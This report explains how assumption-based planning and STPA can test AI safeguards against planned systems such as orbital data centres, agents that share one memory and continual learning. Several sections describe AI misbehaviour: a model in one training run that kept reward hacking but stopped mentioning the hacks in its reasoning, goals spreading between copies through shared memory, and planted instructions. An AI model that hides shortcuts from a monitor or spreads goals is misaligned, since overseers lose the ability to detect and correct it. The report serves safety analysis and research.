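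Google's project, Suncatcher, is further along in that its prototype reached orbit on 1 October 2026, as Beals (2026) announced in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*. The prototype carries four of Google's own AI chips to test how they cope with launch, radiation and extreme temperatures. But the project is also much more tentative. Rojas (2026), in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*, describes the prototype as an early step in a research effort. The 81 satellites come from a research paper, and Google's actual plans may differ.

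Starcloud raised $250 million in August 2026 to run AI models in orbit (Dina, 2026, *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*). Its plans include two different systems. Its FCC application describes 88,000 separate satellites, while Forethought describes a long-term vision of a large station with docking ports for computing modules of about 40 megawatts each. Even an analysis of Starcloud alone would therefore need two versions, one for each system.

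### Can anyone reach the hardware and switch it off?

Many safeguards for AI depend on an operator or an authority being able to reach the hardware, inspect it and switch it off. At a data centre on Earth, a technician can get to the machine, an inspector can enter with a court order, and the electricity company can cut the power. None of these works for a satellite that generates its own electricity. Forethought expects no maintenance visits for the foreseeable future. Physical inspection would have to happen before launch, and afterwards everyone would rely on data the satellite sends down.

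SpaceX would have the strongest control as an operator. It builds the rocket and the satellites, runs the Starlink network that could carry the commands, and has owned an AI laboratory since it acquired xAI. But an authority would need that one company's cooperation at every step. Scale adds another difficulty. Christensen and Shi point out that small failure rates per satellite become serious across a huge constellation. They are concerned with collisions and debris, but the same arithmetic applies to shutdown, because a command that works on 99.9 per cent of a million satellites leaves a thousand running.

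Google's reference design has few enough satellites for an operator to confirm the state of each one. But they would fly in a cluster, perhaps less than a kilometre apart, and a satellite without power cannot hold its position. So a safe off switch would have to stop the AI chips while leaving navigation and propulsion running. SpaceX has a similar problem, since each Starlink satellite makes around 35 to 40 manoeuvres a year to avoid collisions.

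If Starcloud built its station, part of the assumption might hold, because the station would have a docking port for visiting spacecraft and one large solar array to disconnect. Nobody has yet assembled a data centre this way. Starcloud's 88,000 separate satellites would offer neither advantage.

Governments are responsible for the satellites their companies launch, as the Atlantic Council's *Space Technology & Innovation* explains, but no legal framework governs how data moves between corporate-owned space systems. An American regulator could give orders to SpaceX, Google or Starcloud, but it would have to ask Beijing about the satellites of ADA Space, whose Chinese constellation has already run Alibaba's Qwen3 model in orbit.

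Attacking a satellite is a poor substitute for being able to switch it off. An anti-satellite missile costs tens of millions of dollars, more than the satellite it would destroy, and leaves debris that threatens other spacecraft. China, Russia and the United States are developing spacecraft that can approach a satellite to inspect or disable it, but Forethought expects that using them against whole constellations would require heavy investment.

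Forethought concludes that the lack of access would also make stealing a model from orbit substantially harder, because with no staff on site, a spy cannot bribe a technician or plug in a device. The ground stations remain a weak point that attackers could exploit, and for the same reason they are probably the best place for an authority to intervene. An analyst would therefore record that, under this design, the assumption behind physical shutdown fails while the one behind protection from theft becomes more secure.

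### Will anyone build them at scale?

The main doubt is the cost of launch. Forethought estimates that orbital data centres would match the cost of those on Earth at about $100 per kilogram launched, compared with roughly $1,500 in early 2026. Reaching that price depends almost entirely on SpaceX reusing its Starship rocket many times. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, calculates a higher break-even figure but also starts from a higher current launch price. If a satellite needs 40 kilograms for each kilowatt of computing, and infrastructure on Earth costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, matching that cost leaves $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch the spacecraft. The public price of a dedicated Falcon 9 launch alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that amount. Tomaswick (2026), in *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers*, reports Turyshev's criticism that companies are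 basing their plans on back-of-the-envelope calculations.

In Forethought's model, cooling looks like less of an obstacle than many people assume, although nobody has flown suitable radiators at the required scale. Chip failures are a bigger concern. If 9 per cent of chips fail each year and nobody can replace them, about 38 per cent will have failed after five years. Slow links between satellites would also probably limit most designs to running models rather than training them, and an analyst's scenario should reflect that.

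Christensen and Shi note that SpaceX mentioned unproven technologies and uncertain commercial viability in the documents for its stock market listing. Such documents have to warn investors about risks, so the warnings are weaker evidence than they sound, but they are still a reason for caution about the company's public timetable. Its record with Starlink is another reason, since SpaceX has deployed fewer than 10,000 of the 42,000 satellites it aims to have by 2030, according to S&P Global.

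Forethought thinks orbital computing is unlikely to be a meaningful share of total computing before 2030, unless AI transforms the economy first. Its slow scenario has about 4 gigawatts in orbit by the end of 2031, and its fast one has up to 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Because this range is so wide, the analyst needs one scenario with a few hundred satellites and another with tens of thousands. Most of the problems with access appear in both, but the thousand satellites that miss a shutdown command appear only if SpaceX builds nearly everything it has applied for.

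### When one plan depends on another

These companies compete for customers, but some also need each other. Google's prototype reached orbit on a SpaceX rocket. Dina reports that Starcloud has money for satellites but will find launches hard to book once SpaceX retires the Falcon 9 in 2028, and Forethought estimates that Starship's closest competitors are three to five years behind. It is therefore hard to believe that Starcloud would still deploy thousands of satellites by 2030 if Starship failed, so an analyst can drop that scenario. Dependencies of this kind shorten the list of joint scenarios considerably.

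Dependencies between plans also create hazards. The American applications rely on laser links to communications networks such as Starlink to carry most of their data. Suppose one company's data centre receives its shutdown commands through another company's network. If an authority orders the network to close during an emergency, the data centre may keep running with no way to receive a shutdown command. Each plan could look safe on its own because each company assumes the other's system will be working.

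### Safety promises that depend on competitors

Safeguards can also depend on competitors' plans. Some developers' safety frameworks let them relax a safeguard if a competitor deploys a comparable model without it. Stelling and colleagues found that several of the twelve developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across developers over time.

The justification for such clauses is that one company's restraint achieves little once the danger is available elsewhere. If criminals can use a rival's unprotected model, strict filters on an equally capable one stop very few of them. The careful company also loses customers, and perhaps its influence over how the industry develops, to a less careful one.

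This argument is strongest for misuse, where one model can substitute for another. It is much weaker for accidents and loss of control, where each company adds its own risk. Suppose removing a certain safeguard gives each company's agents a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If a second company removes the safeguard after the first, the chance of at least one disaster rises from 2 to nearly 4 per cent, assuming the two risks are independent.

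If several companies have such clauses and each may match its weakest rival, one careless company can bring all the others down to its level. A stricter clause might let a company relax its safeguards only if it stays at least one level above that rival on some agreed scale. Suppose two companies are both at level 8. If they judge each other correctly, neither may relax. But if each underestimates the other by two levels, the first sees a rival at 6 and relaxes to 7. The second then sees a rival at 5 and relaxes to 6, and the first responds by going to 5. This continues until the safeguards are gone, even though both companies believe they are keeping their promise. The required margin prevents this only if it is at least as large as the companies' errors about each other.

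Such errors are likely because the frameworks are vague. Most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions like pausing development, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell who makes the final decision. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described in detail a role close to that of a dedicated executive risk officer. The scores measure what companies had written by late 2025, and their actual practice may be better or worse.

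Another possible condition is that relaxing a safeguard must add little to the existing risk. If "existing" means the risk on the day of the decision, each company that relaxes a safeguard raises the starting point for the next. Ten increases of one percentage point would then add ten points without any company exceeding the limit. Measuring every increase from a fixed level would prevent this, but companies would first have to say how much risk they accept, and all twelve scored below 25 per cent on doing so.

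The clauses also change how an analyst should estimate the chance that several companies drop a safeguard. Suppose each of three companies has a 10 per cent chance of dropping it in a given year for reasons of its own. If they decide independently, the chance that all three drop it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If the other two always follow whoever goes first, the chance that all three drop it equals the chance that at least one does, which is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. Real clauses allow companies to follow but don't require it, so the true figure should lie between the two.

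The law may not stop companies from relaxing their safeguards one after another. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a company arguably doesn't violate its framework by relaxing a safeguard when a clause in it allows that. The company that goes first may not have published a framework at all.

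## Testing today's safety assumptions against the plan

Once a scenario describes a future system, the analyst can check whether today's safeguards would still work in it. The check has five steps:

1. List every safeguard that the developer relies on today.
2. Write down what must be true for each safeguard to work.
3. Mark the assumptions whose failure would defeat the safeguard.
4. For each marked assumption, look for a planned change that would make it false.
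5. Say what would replace the safeguard if that happened.

For the invented company whose web-reading agents will share one memory, a first pass might produce this:

| Safeguard today | What must be true | Change that makes it false | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators restart a copy that misbehaves | A restarted copy starts clean | Every copy reloads the shared memory | Return the memory to an earlier version, then restart |
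| Testers examine the model before release | The model in use behaves like the one they tested | The memory changes every day | Repeat the tests with samples of the real memory |
| Each copy can open only its own customer's documents | What a copy reads stays with that copy | Copies write notes that other copies read | A separate memory for each customer |
| A monitor reads the model's written reasoning | The reasoning mentions what the model did | Training that penalises suspicious reasoning | Checks on the actions themselves |

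Each replacement has its own assumptions, so the analyst has to put it through the same steps. Restoring an earlier version of the memory works only if someone can tell when the planted sentence arrived. Separate memories keep one customer's documents away from another's copies, but the company then loses most of the benefit of sharing.

### From Army planning to safety engineering

The steps adapt a method that RAND, an American research institute, developed for the US Army around 1990. The Army had been extrapolating trends to describe the world it would face up to 30 years ahead. RAND's researchers started instead from the assumptions in the Army's existing plans, which planners can examine no matter how uncertain the future is. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's current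 operations or plans. An assumption is important if its being false would require significant changes to those plans.

By this definition, an assumption about something important can itself be unimportant. The Army expected to fight alongside allies and had spent heavily preparing to do so, but its plans would still have worked in a war without them. It also assumed that its long-range weapons would be effective, and if they weren't, the whole concept was at risk. In a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls assumptions of this second type "load-bearing".

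The RAND team tried the method on a draft of the Army's future doctrine. They read the documents, interviewed the writers, and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions. Fifteen were explicit in the documents, and the team had to infer the other eight. Of the examples the team published, only the inferred ones were arguably important.

To find plausible changes that could make the assumptions false, they then asked 16 experts, almost half of them serving officers, to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep. Each expert had to guess the Army's new role, but could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. The questions showed what the experts thought might have changed. One question was, in effect, whether there had been major breakthroughs in weapons technology, and the team matched this to the assumption about long-range weapons. An AI engineer who imagined waking up in 2028 might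 ask whether agents still forget everything between tasks.

RAND had no systematic procedure for this matching and described it as a creative process. An analyst working from published plans has an easier job, because the plans already list many of the changes. Dewar and colleagues also suggest using different people to identify the assumptions and the changes. Identifying the assumptions takes detailed knowledge of the organisation, but outsiders may be better at thinking of changes.

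For the last step, RAND distinguishes *shaping actions*, which help keep an assumption true, from *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure. As a shaping action, the company could block any copy that has read a web page from writing to the memory. As a hedging action, it could keep clean backups of the memory.

Nancy Leveson, the engineer behind STPA, brought the idea into safety engineering. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015), she proposes that organisations monitor the assumptions behind their safeguards and treat a weakening assumption as an early warning of an accident. One of her examples is the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, where a release of toxic gas in 1984 caused one of the worst industrial accidents in history. A refrigeration unit was supposed to keep the chemical at a safe temperature, and an alarm was supposed to sound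 if it warmed up. The decision to turn the unit off, probably to save money, defeated both safeguards, because the plant also raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound.

Leveson wants analysts to ask whether an assumption could fail during the system's lifetime, without estimating how likely that is, because such estimates have a poor record. The estimate for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries was one failure in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000, almost 400 times the expected rate.

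Taken literally, Leveson's rule would put nearly everything on the list, since very few failures are impossible. She accepts that plausibility is partly a stand-in for likelihood, and she would let engineers ignore a meteorite hitting an aircraft. This is less of a problem when the analyst works with scenarios, because the analyst then asks whether the assumption would hold in one particular system.

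### What aviation asks about existing safeguards

The European aviation method asks how future changes, alone or in combination, would affect the strength of each safeguard. Masson and Morier break this into six questions, which the AI company could answer as follows:

- **What new safeguards might the change require?** Someone or something has to check what enters the memory.
- **Does any safeguard affect several hazards, and in which direction?** Deleting old entries removes planted instructions, but may also remove a warning that one copy left for the others.
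- **Does the change alter the kind of safeguard needed?** Operators need a way to repair the shared memory as well as restart single copies.
- **Does it alter how well the safeguard works, or what it costs?** Checking entries by hand is cheap while only staff write them, but not once every copy does.
- **Does the effect change over time?** A test of the memory in its first week reveals little about the memory a year later.
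- **What has to change in the safeguards, old or new?** The instructions for operators should now cover the memory as well as the copy.

Analysts can easily forget to ask whether a safeguard will keep working over time, because one that works on the day of release looks finished. Masson and Morier also ask analysts to check whether a new safeguard interferes with the work or introduces risks of its own. In large organisations, they recommend that one team look for problems and another design solutions.

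### Is the tested model the one in use?

Nearly all testing before release depends on the assumption that users will get the system that the testers examined. This has mostly been true because developers freeze a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, before they test and release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. When developers update a model, they can test the new version before users receive it.

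In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues express the assumption mathematically. They write the probabilities of a system's possible outputs as p(· | z, x), where x is the input and z is the system's internal state, including its weights and anything it has stored. In a frozen system, z never changes, so the same input gives the same probabilities for every user on every day, and a tester's results apply to all of them. In a system that learns, each session can change z.

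An analyst should list two separate assumptions, that the deployed copies match the tested system and that they match each other, because a plan may break only one. If each customer's copy kept its own memory, the company would soon be running thousands of systems that differed from each other and from the tested one. If all the copies shared a single memory, they would stay alike but would all come to differ from the tested system.

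The Oxford group and Pacchiardi and colleagues disagree about whether memory counts as continual learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise three levels of continual learning: learning within one session, learning through stored information that lasts between sessions, and changes to the system's own parameters, such as its weights. The Oxford group reserves the term for changes to the weights, because a developer can delete a harmful document from a memory store, whereas nobody knows how to remove a harmful pattern reliably from a model's weights.

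The broader definition is more useful for the safety assumption. The company's agents could have frozen weights and still behave differently from the tested system because they read different notes. The Oxford group's distinction matters at the fifth step, when the analyst looks for a replacement. With either kind of learning, the company can return to an earlier version if it has kept one, but removing a single bad lesson while keeping the good ones is much easier when the lessons are stored as text.

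#### How a tested system changes

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware. Some users then object to its refusals, saying they are security professionals, and many of them are. CodeBot learns that people who object usually have a good reason, so it refuses less often. After six months, the original test result no longer describes it, even though nobody has attacked it. It may also have become better at exploiting vulnerabilities by working with security researchers.

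Something similar could happen at the company whose model has frozen weights. One copy might write in the shared memory that customers who object to a refusal are usually professionals, and all the other copies would read it, though a reviewer could at least find the note.

The third post in a sequence on the forum LessWrong, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes the general problem as the loss of a "last-mover advantage". Developers currently apply safety training near the end, so little can undo it afterwards. If the model keeps learning after deployment, that learning comes last, and nobody has chosen what it learns with safety in mind. The post compares this with people who become less honest about their time when their employer rewards billable hours. It also considers agents that revise their goals after reflecting on them, and goals that spread between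 copies through a shared memory.

Testing the system with a realistic memory is difficult. Testers can fill a memory with invented entries, but real entries build on each other over months, and that history is hard to fake. Testers could use samples of the real memory, but these soon go out of date. At the rate given earlier, 100,000 entries a day, the memory would gain 700,000 entries during a week of testing, and the testers would have seen none of them.

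#### What could replace the test

The Oxford group suggests four possible replacements, none of them fully developed. Regulators could require a new test whenever a system drifts too far from its tested state, require detailed logs of what the system learns, or monitor systems continuously instead of approving them once. Developers could separate the parts that learn from those that hold the safety training. However, a system that learns from everything may learn from constant testing how to pass the tests without becoming safe.

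Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system's behaviour could change, as well as how it behaves at the start. Before release, testers would run copies of the system through many sequences of experience in a closed environment to map the behaviours it could develop. After release, monitors would try to forecast how each system will change. This seems the right aim for a company whose agents never stop learning, but it depends on forecasts that nobody can yet make reliably.

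Simpler measures are available for a memory made of text. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, proposes that users should be able to read an agent's memories, add or delete them, and detach them from the rest of the system, and that agents should not be able to edit them. Detaching the memory would restore the system the company tested, but the copies would lose everything they had learned. The LessWrong post likewise describes learning as much less risky when people can read the changes and the system's drift is limited. But it notes that text is easy to copy, so an agent could reproduce its learning elsewhere without stealing any weights.

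#### What developers have released and reported

Memory that lasts between sessions is already common. ChatGPT can recall details from earlier chats, and subagents in Anthropic's Claude Code can share a file of notes while working on the same task. Changing a model's weights during use is less established. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe it as a subject of research, and in January 2026 the Oxford group thought it was still some way off for frontier models. An analyst should check each developer's latest plans before relying on either judgement.

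*Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, examines whether developers have considered what happens when a model's goals change after release. Redwood argues that a model may behave well in tests and adopt a dangerous goal only in rare situations that arise in real use. That goal could then spread to other copies through shared code, memory files or altered prompts. Redwood considers this the most plausible near-term way for a model to start working consistently against its developer, although it thought this quite unlikely with the models of the time. A milder precedent occurred when xAI's Grok kept calling itself "MechaHitler" on X.

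Of the reports Redwood examined, only Anthropic's on Claude Mythos discussed such spreading. The documents for Google's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not. Meta's report on Muse Spark assessed the overall risk of losing control but did not discuss this route. Even Anthropic did not include it in its overall conclusions about risk.

Anthropic's main reason for not worrying was that Mythos was too poor at secret long-term planning to spread its goals without someone noticing. Redwood largely agreed. But greater capability would make this safety assumption false, and every developer plans to make each new model more capable. Developers have released newer models since Redwood's review, so the assumption needs to be compared with their plans again. An outside analyst could start with the section on key assumptions in the loss-of-control risk assessment in Google's *Gemini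 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

### Does the written reasoning mention what the model did?

A model in training sometimes finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor that reads this reasoning can easily find a shortcut mentioned there. Relying on this safeguard means assuming that models usually mention their shortcuts.

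Training can make this assumption false. If the process that scores the model also sees its reasoning, a model that admits to a shortcut may lose points, which it can recover by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. Google examined a small training run of this type, which was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes Google's report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, the model used 61 per cent fewer words associated with hacking, but signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

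Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and that their number also grew by 26 per cent. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and left out about 11. Of the 126 at the end, it would have mentioned about 80 and left out about 46, so the number of unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled. But anyone counting suspicious words would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half.

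In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the model's silence about hacks in the other run, though the comparison covers only two runs. An analyst should therefore check a developer's plans for any training that scores the reasoning, even for a harmless purpose such as making it shorter.

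The first replacement is to keep the reasoning out of the scoring. The developer should also check the solutions for hacks and measure how many of them the reasoning doesn't mention. Even at the start of Google's run, about one hack in nine went unmentioned in the reasoning, so the assumption was never completely true.

Continual learning could weaken this safeguard as well. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a monitor adjusted to the released version of a model may miss new kinds of failure as the model's reasoning changes. A company that plans to let its models keep learning therefore can't rely on the monitor to make up for outdated tests.

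### Assumptions too familiar to write down

The procedure depends on the second step, and analysts easily overlook what everyone in their field takes for granted. For years, hardly anyone would have thought to write "the weights do not change during use" beside a test result, because this was true of every major product. Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that planners can never know when their list is complete.

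Success makes the problem worse. Dewar describes how a plan that works becomes standard procedure, until people forget its assumptions or feel unable to question them. Leveson notes that before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, many people in the oil industry believed that blowout preventers, the devices that seal a well in an emergency, never failed. They believed this even though ineffective preventers had already contributed to several serious accidents.

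Analysts can reduce the problem by starting from a planned change, such as the shared memory, rather than from a safeguard. They then ask everyone who runs a safeguard how the change would affect their work. Dewar also recommends showing the list to outsiders with a note that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of. An outsider may then add one that seemed too obvious for the planners to have missed.

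The evidence that this works comes mostly from the people who developed it. In late 2000, Dewar's team pointed out to a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans assumed the economic boom would continue. He was taken aback, and the market fell before the company had fully considered the alternative. Dewar reports that a typical application finds one or two hidden assumptions of this importance, but there is no count of the ones it misses. Leveson uses STPA to derive the assumptions from a description of how the system is controlled, in order to rely less on what people remember.

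## Analysing control and feedback in a system that is only planned

A description of a system's control and feedback sets out who or what gives orders, what the orders act on, and how the results are reported back. An analyst can often write one from a published plan, long before anyone has chosen the parts or knows how often they break. Such a description is useful because many accidents begin with poor control rather than a broken part.

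### Accidents in which nothing breaks

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because its engines stopped too early. The software had to switch off the engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. These sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. This was normal, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements, perhaps because nobody expected the software to be running at that point. Its programmers had started it early to spread the load on the processor. The software registered the false signal as a landing and stopped the engines 40 metres above the surface.

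Leveson and Thomas (2018) use this case in their handbook on STPA. No component failed, since the sensors, engines and software all did what their designers had specified. In another of their examples, a car rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled on ferries in Washington State, the ferries' movement triggered the device, and the ferry service stopped until tow trucks could clear the decks.

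Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. A *controller*, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, sends *control actions* to a *controlled process* and receives *feedback* about its state. For example, an air traffic controller tells a pilot to climb and watches the aircraft's altitude on a screen. The controller chooses actions using a *process model*, a picture of what state the process is in and how it will respond. Accidents happen when control is too poor to keep the system within certain constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Poor control can result from a broken part, but also from a wrong process model, as when the lander's software registered a landing that had not happened.

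Older methods start from failures. In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers divide the system into components, list the ways each can fail, and trace the effects of each failure on the whole system. In *fault tree analysis*, they start with an unwanted event, such as an explosion, and work back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. If they know how often each part fails, they can estimate how often the event will occur.

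Leveson and Thomas accept that these methods suit the electrical and mechanical equipment engineers designed them for. But the calculation assumes that each part behaves the same way in the system as it does alone and that failures occur at random, which isn't true of software or people. A planned system also usually has no failure rates to put into the calculation.

The contrast is less sharp in practice, because engineers can also treat a wrong output from software as a failure. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) did this for a car's collision-avoidance braking system in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. HAZOP, a form of guided brainstorming, starts from deviations rather than breakdowns. These methods still look for a point where something departs from its design, but an accident can happen without any such departure.

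### Finding the control loops in a plan

At the concept stage, engineers usually describe a system in ordinary prose and leave many assumptions unwritten. At this stage they also make 70 to 80 per cent of the decisions that affect safety, according to an estimate from the defence industry. In *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development*, Fleming (2015) therefore adapted Leveson's model into STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), a method that needs no detailed design.

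The method starts from a *concept of operations*, a document that describes who will control what in a future system, through what actions and with what feedback. AI developers rarely publish one, so an outside analyst has to assemble one from announcements, system cards and similar material.

*Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) explains how to read the document. For each passage, the analyst asks who or what is acting and whether its role in a control loop is that of a controller, a controlled process, an actuator (which carries out commands) or a sensor (which supplies feedback). The analyst notes the reason for each choice, draws the individual loops, and joins them into one diagram with the highest authority at the top.

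The analyst then makes three checks on the diagram:

1. Is somebody responsible for preventing each hazard, and do any of that person's other goals conflict with this?
2. Does each controller have a suitable goal, a way to act, and feedback about the result?
3. If several controllers can affect the same thing, do their commands and their pictures of it agree?

Fleming and Leveson applied the checks to an American plan for air traffic in which each aircraft would follow an agreed path through space and time. Air traffic controllers would have to keep aircraft apart and return any stray aircraft to its path. The first check showed that these duties can conflict. If a second aircraft is in the way, a controller who returns the first to its path, as assigned, brings the two too close together. The remedy was to give separation priority in every procedure, algorithm and display. For instance,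 if the alarms for both duties go off together, the separation alarm should be more prominent. The third check showed that an aircraft could receive approved paths from both air traffic control and its own airline. Fleming and Leveson suggested that the airline should stop negotiating paths once a flight was active.

Another team had already done a conventional preliminary hazard analysis of this plan. It listed the cause of a ground controller's mistake as "Human error", which doesn't help a designer decide what to change. For software errors, it recommended extensive testing. Fleming and Leveson's results are clearly more useful, but they chose the examples for the comparison, and a more careful team might have produced a better analysis with the conventional method.

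The same reading works on much shorter documents. Suppose a hospital announces that an AI agent will fill gaps in the nursing rota on twelve wards. The agent will read absence reports and staff records, move nurses between wards, and inform them by text message. Ward managers will be able to reverse any change. From this, an analyst can extract three loops:

| Controller | What it controls | Control action | Feedback mentioned |
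|---|---|---|---|
| Rota agent | Which nurses work on which ward | Move a nurse | Absence reports, staff records |
| Ward manager | The agent's changes | Reverse a change | None |
| Hospital management | The agent | None mentioned | None |

The second loop is incomplete because a manager can't reverse a change without hearing about it. The third is almost entirely undefined, since the announcement doesn't cover who can switch the agent off or what would prompt them to. Nobody has the job of checking that a ward still has the right skills after a move. Coordination is also a problem, because if a manager brings a nurse back, the agent will detect the same gap and may move the nurse away again.

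Each gap is a finding in itself. The hospital may have designed a way to notify managers and left it out of the announcement, or it may not have thought of one. An outside analyst can't tell which without asking. If the hospital doesn't answer, the analyst should write one scenario with the notification and one without it, because simply assuming the notification exists would hide the gap.

### The four steps of STPA

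STPA applies the same accident model in more detail. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting it during early concept work too, so an analyst can extract the loops with STECA and then examine them with STPA. The hospital's agent can illustrate all four steps of STPA.

#### Losses and hazards

The analyst first agrees with the people affected on which losses matter. Here, the losses could be harm to a patient and harm to a nurse through exhaustion. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) defines a loss more broadly, as a failure to respect something a stakeholder values. On that definition, the list could also include nurses losing any say over which days they work.

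The next step is to list the hazards that could lead to these losses. For example, a ward might have patients on ventilators but no nurse trained to operate them, or a nurse might work without enough rest between shifts. The hospital can act on both of these conditions, unlike a flu epidemic. Negating a hazard gives a constraint the system must satisfy, such as "every ward with patients on ventilators must have a nurse on duty who can operate them".

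#### The control structure

The analyst then draws the controllers and controlled processes, with arrows down for control actions and up for feedback. The table of loops is a first version. Suppose the hospital explains that managers receive an email summary of all changes at six each evening. The second loop is now complete, but it is slow. If the agent moves a nurse at eight in the morning, the manager may not find out for ten hours, by which time the shift could be over.

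#### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, the analyst takes each control action and asks how it could create a hazard in four ways: if the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it is unsafe, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for the wrong length of time. For the action "move a nurse to another ward", the answers could be:

| Kind | Unsafe control action |
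|---|---|
| Not given | The agent moves nobody to a ward whose only ventilator nurse is ill |
| Given wrongly | The agent moves a ward's only ventilator nurse to another ward |
| Wrong timing or order | The agent moves a ventilator nurse before the replacement has arrived |
| Wrong duration | The agent keeps a borrowed nurse after the nurse's own ward has become short |

Each entry has to include the circumstances, because moving a nurse isn't dangerous in itself. The analyst also records which hazard each entry leads to, so that anyone can later trace a safety requirement back to the loss it should prevent. At this stage it doesn't matter how likely the action is or whether an existing safeguard would catch it.

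#### Loss scenarios

The last step is to work out why an unsafe control action might happen, or why the result might be just as bad without one. A loss scenario is a chain of causes, so it is narrower than the scenarios that describe a whole future system. John Thomas, the handbook's co-author, later proposed looking in four places around the loop. For the ward that loses its only ventilator nurse, they could give these scenarios:

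- **The controller.** The staff records are correct, but the hospital has told the agent to leave as few shifts empty as possible, so the agent counts nurses and ignores their skills.
- **The feedback.** The records show a second ventilator nurse on the ward, whose certificate expired last week.
- **The path of the command.** The agent cancels the move in time, but the nurse receives only the first text message.
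- **The controlled process.** The agent orders nothing, and the nurse goes to help a colleague next door.

The hospital would need a different remedy for each of these scenarios. It could change the agent's goal, check the dates on certificates, require nurses to confirm messages, or make them tell someone before leaving the ward. Improving the model would help with the first scenario at most. Each remedy changes the control structure, so the analyst has to check it too.

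### Automated driving on the Tokaido Shinkansen

Suzuki's MIT master's thesis, *Safety Analysis and Design Improvement for Semi-Automatic Train Operation* (2025), shows how much an analyst can do with public information. The Central Japan Railway Company (JR Central) plans to introduce partly automated driving on its high-speed line between Tokyo and Osaka from about 2028. A new system will control the train's speed and stop it at stations, while a driver stays in the cab for emergencies. The existing system that keeps trains apart and within the speed limit will remain. Drivers will also take over operating the doors from conductors.

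Suzuki wrote the concept of operations himself from what JR Central and other railways had published. He filled the gaps with assumptions and warns that the real design may differ. The resulting control structure has 20 control actions, for which he found 59 unsafe control actions. Writing one scenario for each unsafe control action at each of Thomas's four places in the loop would produce 236 basic scenarios. Suzuki worked out 11 in detail, most of which involve no component failure.

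In one case, the control centre tells a driver by radio to slow down because there may be something on the track. Soon afterwards it sends an electronic speed limit for a different section further ahead. Both instructions are correct and reach the driver, but the driver assumes that the new limit on the display is the radio order in electronic form and stops slowing the train by hand.

In another scenario, a train's brakes wear down. When drivers stop trains themselves, they notice if a train repeatedly needs harder braking than usual, and report it to maintenance. The automatic system would brake harder without alerting anyone as long as the train stopped in the right place, until the brakes were too weak and the train overran the platform. Suzuki recommends comparing expected and actual braking and alerting maintenance if they keep differing.

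An analyst could easily miss this feedback, because the drivers provide it as a by-product of their work. The hospital may have similar feedback. Ward managers who fill gaps by telephone learn which wards nurses try to avoid, and that can be an early sign of a problem. Once the agent fills the gaps, nobody makes those calls, so the hospital loses this feedback.

The thesis has an important limitation as evidence of what outsiders can do, because JR Central gave Suzuki the time and money for his studies. He may have known where to look, even though he built the description from public sources. He also didn't run a fault tree analysis or an FMEA on the same system. He argues from how those methods work that they could overlook such scenarios, but doesn't show that a team using them would have.

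STPA can also help compare versions of a plan. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis Applied to the Superconductive Maglev System*, Yokoyama (2026) compared two versions of Japan's magnetic levitation line, which is still under construction and will have no drivers on its trains. In one version, a conductor can intervene in an emergency, and the other does not have this role. The conductor provides a backup but also brings new hazards. It may be unclear whether the conductor or the control room should act, and a conductor isolated in a fast-moving train can easily misjudge the situation. JR Central also supported this thesis.

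The finding is relevant to any planned AI system that includes a person who can intervene. If the hospital appoints a night supervisor who can also reverse the agent's changes, a second person can catch mistakes. But the ward manager and the supervisor may each assume that the other has checked the rota.

### Does STPA find more than older methods?

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios the older methods found and many more, often ones that involved software or in which nothing failed. They add that it took much less time and money. These are strong claims from people who developed and promote the method, and the handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the details.

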